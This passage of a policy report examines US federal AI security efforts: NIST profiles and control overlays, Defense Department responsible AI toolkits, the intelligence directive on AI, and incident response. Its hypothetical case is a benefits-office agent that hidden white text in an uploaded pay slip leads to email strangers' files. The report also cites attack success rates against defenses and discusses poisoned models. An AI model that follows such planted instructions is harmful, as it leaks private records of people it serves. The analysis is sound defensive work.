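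The more general one is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, numbered IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes that many organizations use to plan their defenses. The framework groups these outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile goes through the outcomes and covers what AI changes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and withstanding attacks that use AI.

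For example, one outcome in the framework is that an organization gives each user and program only the access it needs. In the benefits office, a security officer could turn this into a yes-or-no question about whether the agent can open any file other than the current claimant's. The Profile is organized so that officers can turn every outcome into a question, although many of the answers will be less clear.

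The Profile is unfinished. NIST began work on it in February 2025, before the plan, and took comments on a preliminary draft from December 16, 2025, to January 30, 2026. NIST intended to publish a fuller draft in 2026, followed by another workshop and a final version.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of security controls, which are safeguards such as keeping logs or restricting accounts. Federal agencies have to choose controls from it for their systems, so it has more influence in government than most NIST publications. An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular situation by specifying which controls to use and how. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

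Work on the overlays has gone slowly. NIST aimed to release a first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked which controls to add. That month, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), listed only one publication, the 2025 taxonomy.

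Neither the Profile nor the overlays appear to be final as of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. NIST has finished a guide to secure software development for generative AI, but it is mainly for developers. A civilian agency that only uses AI would have to work from drafts or adapt the general catalog on its own. NIST says that organizations may adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like, so even the final versions will be optional for agencies unless someone with authority over them makes the suggestions mandatory.

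### Can AI be secure by design?

CISA's secure-by-design campaign grew out of experience with ordinary software, where engineers can often remove a whole class of flaws, such as SQL injection, at the source. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and databases ran them because they could not distinguish commands from data such as customers' names. Programmers learned to send commands and data to the database separately, which prevents the attack when done consistently.

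Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because both come from mixing instructions with data. But nobody has found an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Language models are useful partly because they can follow instructions in ordinary text wherever it appears, and it is hard to remove the vulnerability without also removing that ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

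Tests support the warning. In January 2025, CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, tested an agent against planted instructions. The best known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). They adapted their attacks to each defense and got through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

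These were hard tests, and many of the defenses were academic prototypes used on their own. Commercial systems combine several defenses, and some have improved considerably. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 1% of the time when the model was using a web browser, a rate the company still considered a meaningful risk. The choice of model also matters, since CAISI found Chinese models from DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American ones.

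A low success rate for attacks may still be too high for an agency that processes millions of documents. If 1% of malicious documents get through, and each one's chance is independent of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from failures and the agency may notice the attack, but the agency still cannot ignore a 1% success rate.

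There are theoretical reasons to expect some risk to remain. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behavior. Training can make such prompts rare and hard to find, but it cannot guarantee that none exist.

A system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. Engineers already build safe systems from parts that sometimes fail, and Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious text may produce malicious output. The CAISI slides include Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that applies this idea to agents. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

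The benefits agent has all three, since it reads claimants' uploads, opens their records, and sends emails and payments. To follow the rule, the office could have a clerk approve each payment and email, or it could divide the work between two models as described above. Either would limit the damage from injections that succeed. In this sense, "secure by design" is a reasonable standard for AI, but it applies more to the permissions and checks around a model than to the model itself.

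Such designs have a drawback that the White House did not mention in the plan. An agent that needs approval for every payment saves less work, and a clerk who approves hundreds of payments a day may stop reading the requests. Agencies under pressure to adopt AI quickly will be tempted to give agents more access and fewer checks, and the plan does not prohibit this.

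## Secure AI for defense and intelligence

Under the plan's two secure-design actions, the Defense Department was to keep refining its responsible AI toolkits and ODNI was to publish an AI assurance standard. The White House introduced both with a paragraph about malicious and spurious inputs, but responsible AI and assurance also cover whether a system works when nobody is attacking it.

### How assurance differs from a security check

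The Defense Department's flagship AI project, Maven, finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to whatever looks unusual, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Suppose an Army brigade wants a similar model to spot tanks in drone footage. Its developer trained the model on footage of a desert in summer, but the brigade will use it over northern forests in winter.

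Security staff would ask who could have tampered with the training images, confirm that the model file is the one the company delivered, encrypt the link to the drone and restrict who can log in. A thorough team would also attack the model, perhaps by painting a pattern on a tank to make the model mistake it for a truck. Even if the model passed all these checks, the team might not know whether it recognizes a tank covered in snow.

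Suppose half the vehicles in the company's own test were tanks, and the model found 95% of them and mistook 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. About 98% of its alerts would be correct. If only one vehicle in 100 in the forest is a tank, then out of 10,000 vehicles the model finds 95 of the 100 tanks but also flags 198 tractors, trucks and cars. About two-thirds of its alerts are now wrong, even though its error rates are the same as in the test. If snow causes it to find only 70 of the tanks and flag 6% of the other vehicles, about one alert in ten is correct.

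Assurance means finding this out before the brigade relies on the model. The office buying the model would collect winter footage from the region, test the model separately in snow, fog and darkness, and decide how many false alarms an analyst can handle. It would also write down where the brigade must not use the model, and who can withdraw it if its accuracy falls. Engineers call the resulting argument and its evidence an assurance case. The case must also cover security, because a tank-detection model is unreliable if an enemy can fool it with paint.

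Snowy footage is neither malicious nor spurious, so it falls outside the problem the White House described. But a good toolkit or assurance standard would deal with it, which means the two actions cover failures that the paragraph introducing them leaves out.

### What the Defense Department's toolkits ask

In 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that a system has well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout the system's life. "Governable" means that people can detect a system's unintended consequences and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Five years before the plan, the department had therefore already committed to dealing with AI that misbehaves without being attacked.

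A 2022 strategy and "implementation pathway" turned the principles into tasks for the department's offices. In 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which led the department's AI work, followed with a Responsible AI Toolkit, a website for the program offices that buy or build systems. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out six activities under the acronym SHIELD. A team first establishes what the system is for and which principles and rules apply. It then turns those into requirements, improves the system, evaluates it, logs decisions so that others can trace them, and monitors the system in use.

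Each activity has questions, and CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* tags every item with the kinds of staff who should handle it. The site also links to more than 70 tools, mostly free and open-source software. The brigade's office might use one to measure how well the tank finder works on blurred or darkened images. CDAO did not endorse these tools and expected to replace many of them with its own. It has paid for some of that work through JATIC, a program that, according to CDAO's *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024), develops public software for testing AI.

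In December 2024, CDAO released a version of its toolkit for generative AI. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a way for project leaders to apply an earlier memo on the technology's risks. The White House asked the department to "continue to refine" these products.

A program office mostly checks its own work. The toolkit is voluntary, and CDAO states in its risk guide that the questions are not "go/no-go criteria". The questions also don't replace an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system on the department's networks. The tank finder could get its authorization even if nobody had used the toolkit. Major weapons also go through operational testing, which is closer to assurance, but much military AI is software that isn't a major weapon.

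### What happened to the toolkits after July 2025

Work on the toolkit continued until at least September 2025, when the department's chief of responsible AI presented the slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025). They describe an online portal where teams can share tools and evidence, so that one office can reuse another's tests. The slides also list versions of the toolkit for particular uses, more automation, and a short form with only the most essential questions for rapid deployment.

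Johnson acknowledged that the technology was changing quickly, that the department lacked people trained in assurance, and that methods for testing alignment (whether a system's behavior matches what people intend) were still at an early stage. His remedies were to crowdsource, automate and draw on several disciplines.

CDAO, the office above him, had meanwhile lost rank. Under a December 2021 memo described in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, it reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025, the department moved it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that this treated AI as a research project when the task was to get it into use. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy, said in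 Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the change let the office move much faster. Neither argument was about assurance. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO had also lost many senior and technical staff in 2025 and that its technology directorate had closed.

Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, its office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), or one person for every 126 reported uses.

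GAO recommended that the department address the staffing problem and that CDAO define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials were supposed to settle responsible AI issues. The forum still lacked these basics four years after the department began the work. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported for NPR that officials also acknowledged that projects, including some weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

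On November 13, 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an assurance that existing programs will continue uninterrupted. Eleven days later, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), the office's redesigned website named only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Outsiders could no longer learn from the site who, if anyone, was in charge of responsible AI. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven.

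The Defense Department probably satisfied the plan's undemanding wording. But program offices need help using the toolkits, and the department had few people left who could provide it.

### The case that speed weakens assurance

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy, a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth thus recognized that AI may not do what people intend, even when no one attacks it, and told the department to accept some of that risk.

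Several of his instructions could weaken assurance. He listed authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The toolkits are not requirements, so an office can skip them without asking the board.

Hegseth also wanted the department to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Tests of one version of a model are weak evidence about the next. If an office needs six weeks to assemble realistic test cases and score a model's answers, it could always be testing a model that the department has already replaced.

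The memo also requires officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions. It contains no measure of how often a system is wrong or how well it resists attack. Officials who report monthly on speed will tend to pay more attention to it than to accuracy or security.

In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He also said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, rejecting one of the department's five ethical principles. His definition includes security and legality but omits reliability in unfamiliar conditions and the ability to switch a system off. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department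 carries out its ethical principles, so both meanings seem to be in use.

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the blockers. That goes slightly further than the memo, in which Hegseth redefined the term under a separate heading and told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line. Most of that passage concerns ideology and contract terms. The department was to buy models without ideological "tuning", and its AI contracts were to allow "any lawful use". It followed up in October 2026 with guidance for acquisition leaders on truth-seeking and neutrality, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The contract language may also affect assurance. Developers sometimes forbid a use because they have never tested their model for it, and a buyer who removes that restriction should then do the testing.

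The department answers first that delay is dangerous, because soldiers can die for lack of a useful tool and an enemy with fewer scruples may field one first. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth added that the models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so keeping an old, well-tested one also carries a risk. He wanted operators to try systems in the field and report back within days, which could reveal problems that laboratory testers would not think to look for. On its website, CDAO promised to earn trust by making systems "secure and responsible" and leaving the final decisions to people.

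Some supporters of assurance also deny that speed and care conflict. Johnson said that soldiers adopt systems they trust, and the Council on Foreign Relations called the conflict between adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". The argument holds for systems whose failures are visible to their users, because those users then stop using them.

Field feedback reveals false alarms more reliably than missed targets. In the forest, an analyst would notice within a day that the tank finder kept flagging tractors. But the 30 tanks it missed would produce no alerts and so no complaints, and the brigade might learn of them only when they opened fire. The department's approach is reasonable for software that drafts memos, because a person reads the result and mistakes do little harm. For target recognition, somebody has to look for the missed tanks deliberately, which is the kind of testing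 a hurried office is most likely to cut.

### Directive 505 and the intelligence agencies' missing standard

The plan's other secure-design action builds on an existing rule, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, President Biden's last director of national intelligence, signed it three days before she left office. The Trump administration kept the directive, with technical amendments to reflect its orders against diversity programs. Intelligence Community Directives bind the intelligence agencies, so this one has more force than the Defense Department's toolkits.

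The directive gives the intelligence community a chief AI officer and requires each agency to appoint its own. Several of its rules concern assurance:

- Agencies must keep testing their AI for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals that each agency chooses.
- They must audit their AI periodically and list every model in a central registry.
- They must have a process for responding to "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased" outputs, and for working out who is accountable.
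- They must normally give 30 days' notice before changing a system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.
- Analysts must be able to challenge and reject what an AI system recommends.

These rules apply whether or not anyone has attacked the system. If an intelligence agency ran the tank finder, it would have to look for the drop in accuracy and respond to it, whether the cause was snow or sabotage. Another rule lets staff use "malicious techniques" against their own agency's AI, for example in a test, only if the agency's chief AI officer approves in advance.

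But the directive does not say how large a drop in accuracy counts as a shift, how much testing is enough, or what evidence an agency needs before it approves a system. An agency that chose to test once a year might not learn of the winter problem until spring. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk practices for themselves. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days, but the directive does not give that officer the power to veto it.

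A standard could settle such questions. The directive lets the chief AI officer issue Intelligence Community Standards, which usually contain the detailed rules. The White House did not say what the assurance standard should contain. A useful one would probably have to set minimum tests based on how much harm a system could do, require some of those tests to use conditions missing from the training data, and specify when an agency must test again after an update. It would also need to specify the records another agency would need to rely on the results.

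According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50, §3334m*, federal law already requires the intelligence community's AI policies to cover testing for "attacks or other weaknesses", and requires the community's chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places to test. ODNI would therefore have reason to write something like the standard even if the White House lost interest in the plan.

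No public version of the standard appears to exist as of early December 2026. The *AI Ethics* page on the intelligence community's public website lists four documents: an ethics framework, a set of ethical principles, the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, and interim guidance on acquiring foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). None of them is an assurance standard. ODNI may still have written one, because its *Intelligence Community Directives* page lists directives, including 505, but not the standards issued under them, and ODNI could "publish" a standard on a classified network. In that case the agencies could use it, but companies that sell them AI would learn of it only through contracts, and the public could not judge it.

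### What Congress added

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, sets firmer requirements than the plan. Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including prompt injection, model tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

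In Section 1513, Congress told the department to develop a security framework for AI that contractors build or host for it, and to write the framework into its contract rules. The framework is to cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Some companies may therefore have to meet AI security requirements, but only if they want the department's business.

Both sections are mainly about attackers, while Section 1533 is closer to assurance. It calls for a team from across the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including their performance, by June 2027. That assessment would cover problems like the tank finder's trouble with snow. Because these duties are in a statute, the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. However, the department reports on them to congressional committees, so the public may have trouble tracking its progress.

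In 2025, the department's chief information officer published the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which adapts the department's usual process for managing cybersecurity risk to AI. A security officer deciding whether to allow the tank finder on a network would start with this guide, and could use the toolkit for the questions about snow.

### Data centers and the NSA's center

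In the infrastructure pillar, the White House also recommended that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead work on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It expected agencies to use AI with some of their most sensitive data and wanted the data centers to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is very demanding, since such attackers can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and spend years on one target.

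The buildings must protect both the models' weights and any secrets the models have handled. Because a model may repeat those secrets, Directive 505 requires agencies to determine whether each system could reveal classified data it was exposed to. If it could, its output is normally classified at the highest level of that data, and the system must run on computers approved for that level.

The plan gave no deadline for the data center standards. Nearly six months later, the Department of War still described them as future work, to be done with other agencies. Even a perfectly secure data center would not prevent some failures. An authorized analyst can upload a document that contains a planted instruction, and the tank-finding system would make the same mistakes wherever it ran.

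The NSA's AI Security Center is the government's most specialized group for defending national security AI against attacks. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in September 2023 and placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with defense contractors and other companies. The center bases its advice on what the agency learns from spying on foreign hackers. In April 2024, it issued guidance with CISA and allied governments for organizations that run AI systems built by others, as most military offices do. It followed in May 2025 with guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use.

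The White House did not give the center a task in any of the eight security actions, although its expertise bears on several of them. By October 2026, the NSA was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center, and it joined the federal guidance on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents under that name. Its place in the agency was uncertain. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA began replacing its directorates in September with five "mission centers", including one for AI and another for cybersecurity. The staff had 30 days to make the change, and it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. AI security could belong in either the AI or the cybersecurity center. It might do better under cybersecurity, because an AI center whose main job is to get AI into use would face the same pressure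 for speed as the Defense Department's program offices.

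## How an attack on a federal AI system would be handled

The White House wanted agencies to add AI to their existing incident response procedures. For civilian agencies, most of those procedures are in NIST Special Publication 800-61 and two playbooks that CISA published in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

### The guideline and the playbooks

NIST's guideline is the more general. NIST published its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025, three months before the plan. It replaced an edition from 2012, when incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. In that edition, a separate team worked through a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, then reviewed what had happened.

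Nelson and colleagues expect recovery to take weeks or months and involve lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems and outside companies. They organized the new edition around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover apply to the incident itself.

The new edition contains less practical instruction than the old one because, Nelson and colleagues explain, techniques change too often and vary too much between organizations for a single document to keep up. They list AI, along with privacy and safety, among the risks that should inform decisions during an incident, but a responder could not learn from this which part of a leaking AI system to disconnect. They refer readers to CISA's playbooks for step-by-step examples.

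CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) carry out an executive order that President Biden signed in May 2021. One playbook covers incidents, and the other covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. They apply to civilian agencies and to contractors that run systems for them. Classified and national security systems have separate rules.

The incident playbook applies to "confirmed malicious cyber activity" that is, or could still turn out to be, a major incident. A major incident is, roughly, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy or foreign relations, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. A leak of ten people's medical files might not qualify, but on the first day the agency may not know whether the leak affects ten people or ten thousand. CISA wants agencies to use the playbook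 until they can reasonably rule out a major incident.

### Who declares an incident and who hears about it

The agency itself declares the incident, by reporting it to CISA and alerting its own IT leaders. Agencies must report every cybersecurity incident, however small, within an hour of determining that they have one. CISA then has an hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating.

The agency decides separately whether an incident is "major." Its chief information officer, chief information security officer and the owners of the affected system analyze the question, and CISA can advise them. If personal information has leaked, the agency's senior privacy official also takes part. The agency must report a major incident to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as well as CISA. Where the rules require it, the agency also tells its inspector general and the congressional committees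 that oversee it. CISA took the one-hour deadline from a 2019 OMB memo, and later memos may have changed the details.

Other agencies then have set roles. The FBI leads the investigation of the attacker, CISA helps protect and repair the affected systems, and ODNI coordinates intelligence about the threat. In the most serious cases, CISA or the FBI can recommend forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Covino of IAPS wanted an AI equivalent of this group.

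Each civilian agency keeps a standing authorization on file that allows CISA to search its network for intruders and help respond to an attack. An agency that needs outside help should use this authorization before it turns to a private firm, although CISA sends a team only if one is available. CISA can also bring in the NSA or U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

CISA has the most leverage over an agency at the end of an incident. The agency must submit completed checklists and a final report, and CISA can keep the case open until the agency has done what CISA requires. CISA has less power over the agency's technology contractors. Federal policy requires them to report incidents promptly to the agency and to CISA, but the standing authorization presumably does not let CISA search their computers.

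### Preparing for a leak

Suppose the benefits office's AI assistant runs on a commercial model in the developer's data center. It reads 2,000 uploaded documents a day, opens claimants' records and emails replies. One day it receives the pay slip with white text on a white background and sends a reply with ten strangers' files attached.

Most of the preparation CISA recommends would be as useful here as in any other incident. The office should have an accurate list of its systems, including those that contractors host. It should collect its logs in one place, know what normal activity looks like, rehearse its response, and have a way for staff to talk if email is unsafe.

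But ordinary logs would show only that the assistant's account opened ten records and sent an email, both of which it has permission to do. To find out why it did so, the office also needs a log of everything the model received and produced, including every tool call. A tool call is a model's request for a program to act, for example by opening a record. The log should also identify the version of the model that answered.

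The office should also keep the original pay slip. A program that extracts text from a document usually discards the text's color, so the planted instruction would be readable in the log but invisible to a clerk who opened the file. By comparing the log with the file, an investigator can see that somebody hid the text on purpose.

These logs also create a privacy problem, because they contain copies of the medical files the assistant has read. The privacy official would want the office to delete them quickly, but the responders would want it to keep them. If the office deletes logs after 30 days and the first leak was 60 days ago, nobody will be able to count the victims.

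The office must also prepare with the model's developer. Nelson and colleagues recommend contracts that state what an outside provider will do in an incident, what it may tell others, and when it may act without asking, for instance by switching off a service. For the assistant, the contract should also require the developer to preserve its own records and to notify the office before changing the model. An office that bought the service on standard terms may be unable to demand either.

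### Finding the cause

Security software usually looks for malicious programs, odd logins and connections to suspicious addresses, so the pay slip would not trigger an alarm. A clerk might notice the leak, or the office could use a simple program to check that the claim number on every outgoing attachment matches the case. The same program would find earlier leaks if run on old emails, though it would miss anything the assistant had typed into the body of a message.

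The staff then have to work out why the assistant sent the files. Several causes could produce the same email.

| Possible cause | What the logs would probably show | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Text in an upload that asks for the files, followed by tool calls that match it | Limit what the assistant can open and send |
| Bug in the surrounding software | The model requested one file and a program fetched others | Fix the program |
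| Model error without an attacker | The model requested the wrong files, and nothing in its input explains this | Add checks or change the model |
| Poisoned model | Leaks whenever a certain word or pattern appears, even in harmless documents | Replace or retrain the model |
| Stolen staff account | A login or a change of settings that no employee recognizes | Reset the account and undo the changes |

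The second and third causes involve no attacker, so the answer could determine whether the incident playbook applies at all.

CISA gives responders a list of questions, such as how the intruder got in, which accounts are compromised and whether the intruder can still get back in. The pay slip attack is unusual because the attacker came in through the public upload form, took over no account and has no foothold in the network, but can return at any time by uploading another document.

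Finding the white text does not quite prove that it caused the leak. Investigators can test this by giving the same document to the same model on a separate system with invented records, so that no real data leaks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one try is not enough. If the instruction works 3% of the time, 20 tries have only a 46% chance of reproducing the leak at least once, while 100 tries have a 95% chance. If the developer has changed the model since the incident, even 100 tries may not reproduce it.

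A successful test would not identify who wrote the instruction, so finding that person would take ordinary police work. The claimant is the obvious suspect because the files went to the claimant's email address, but someone else may have prepared the pay slip and have access to that account.

Responders also have to handle the evidence carefully. CISA recommends safe ways of storing and studying malicious programs. A planted instruction needs similar treatment because if security staff ask an AI tool to summarize the logs, the tool will read the instruction too.

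### Containing the leak

In an ordinary intrusion, responders disconnect the infected machines, block the attacker's addresses and change passwords. The pay slip's author has no access to revoke, so responders have to restrict the assistant instead. They can withdraw its permission to send email and open records, which takes minutes if the office has already decided who may do this. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an organization's policy should name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down its technology.

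CISA warns responders against alerting intruders too early. An intruder with several hidden ways into a network may switch to another if defenders close one before finding the rest. That risk is a weaker reason to wait in the pay slip case, because more files could leak with every hour of delay and the attacker has no hidden entrance to protect. It would matter more if the logs showed signs of a stolen account. Blocking the assistant's email is a sensible first step either way, since it stops this leak.

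Switching the assistant off could also delay people's benefits. If clerks can process only 300 of the 2,000 daily documents by hand, the backlog would grow by 1,700 every day. The office could instead let the assistant keep reading documents and drafting replies, but have clerks check and send the replies. Clerks in a hurry might miss a wrong attachment, so the office should also keep the assistant from opening other claimants' records.

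Restarting the assistant may not remove the planted text. It could remain in a saved conversation, in the assistant's notes, or in an index it searches for similar cases. The staff have to find and isolate each copy, or a later query could bring the instruction back.

Preserving evidence is harder because the model runs on an outside developer's machines, which probably serve other customers too. Responders usually copy the disk and memory of an affected machine, but the benefits office can do this only for its own servers. It has to ask the developer to save the relevant logs and keep the same version of the model available. The two may also blame each other, with the developer saying the office gave the assistant too much access and the office saying the model should not have followed instructions in a pay slip.

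Nelson and colleagues point out that a provider may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all its customers. If an insurer using the same model had received similar white text a week earlier, the provider could have warned the benefits office. Whether it may do so depends partly on what its contracts allow it to share.

### Recovery without a patch

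After a conventional attack, responders delete malicious programs, rebuild damaged machines from clean copies and install the missing patch. But the pay slip attack did not alter the model, so reinstalling it would leave the same weakness in place, and there is no general patch for prompt injection.

If the leaks began just after the developer updated the model, the office could roll back to the previous version if the developer still offers it, though that version may have weaknesses that the update fixed. The developer could also train the model to resist such instructions better, but the office cannot do this itself and would have to wait.

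Retraining is mainly a remedy for poisoning. Training spreads a poisoned document's influence across billions of parameters, so engineers cannot simply delete the document from the model. They have to return to a version from before the poisoning, or find the bad data and train a new model without it. The benefits office could face this problem even after a prompt injection. If it fine-tunes the assistant every month on past replies, the reply with ten strangers' files may already be in the training data.

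The most dependable repair, whichever model the office uses, is to let the assistant open only the current claimant's file. CISA's vulnerability playbook already allows this kind of repair. CISA expects agencies to install a patch in most cases, but where a patch is unsuitable they can limit access, isolate the system or permanently change its settings.

Before reconnecting the assistant, the office should attack it again with many versions of the pay slip. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the office can be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. A different kind of attack may succeed more often, so the office would need to watch the assistant closely after it returns to service, as CISA recommends for any system.

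CISA then has to decide whether to close the case. In an ordinary incident, its staff can check that the agency has installed a patch and that no trace of the intruder remains. In this case, they would have to judge whether the new limits on the assistant are strict enough, and the 2021 playbook has no standard for that. Afterward, the office should review what went wrong and add the pay slip to a set of tests it repeats whenever the developer changes the model.

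### What the plan's response actions would add

The first of the plan's three response actions concerns standards, methods and fly-away kits for response teams. Standard methods would help the benefits office at almost every stage, because it would know which logs to keep, how many times to repeat a test and what to demand from a developer. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left such details out of the general guideline, so NIST would probably have to publish them separately. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, which uses the same six functions, is a natural place for them.

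A kit would help less in this case, because a team that traveled to the benefits office would not find the model there. The kit would be more useful if the office ran a model on its own servers. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Running the copy to repeat the attack is harder, because the team would need to bring or borrow expensive chips.

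The second action would require security chiefs to consult chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI. Privacy officials already help decide whether a leak of personal information is a major incident, so the main additions would be the AI officers and CAISI. In the pay slip case, the AI officer could say which other systems read uploads, and CAISI might know whether the same instruction works on other models.

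The security chief should not have to wait for their answers before blocking the assistant's email. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from November 30, reports numerous intrusions, some at civilian agencies, in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and on a larger scale. The targets were not necessarily AI systems, but the alert shows why a slow response is becoming more dangerous. A sensible rule would let the security chief contain the leak and notify CISA first, and require consultation before the assistant returns to service.

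The third action, on sharing vulnerability information, rests on Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). Its AI clause gave Defense, Homeland Security and ODNI until November 1, 2025, to add AI vulnerabilities and compromises to their existing processes and coordinate on them through interagency channels. The clause does not require them to publish anything, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they met the deadline.

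The benefits office belongs to none of the three organizations, so the clause would affect it mainly through Homeland Security, which includes CISA. If the clause worked as intended, CISA would record the pay slip as an AI incident and share "indicators of compromise for AI systems" with other agencies.

It is unclear what those indicators would be. Conventional ones include the internet addresses an attacker used, and CISA warns that these soon go out of date because attackers change them. The exact wording of a planted instruction would probably go out of date even faster, since the attacker can rephrase it in seconds. Descriptions of behavior would last longer. For example, defenders who looked for assistants that read an upload and then open other people's records would catch many versions of the attack.

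CISA's vulnerability playbook also fits AI imperfectly. It sorts systems into three groups: not affected, susceptible (vulnerable, with no sign of exploitation and repairs under way) and compromised. Nearly every assistant that reads outside documents is susceptible to prompt injection and will remain so, so the label is of little use for setting priorities. Agencies could make the categories more useful by reporting specific, repairable flaws, such as an assistant's ability to open every claimant's file.

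A 2026 executive order has since added another voluntary channel, a clearinghouse where agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to HSToday's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Advance AI Innovation and Security*.

### An earlier playbook for sharing information

CISA had begun preparing for AI incidents before the plan. In 2024, it ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a simulated attack on an AI system. Participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department.

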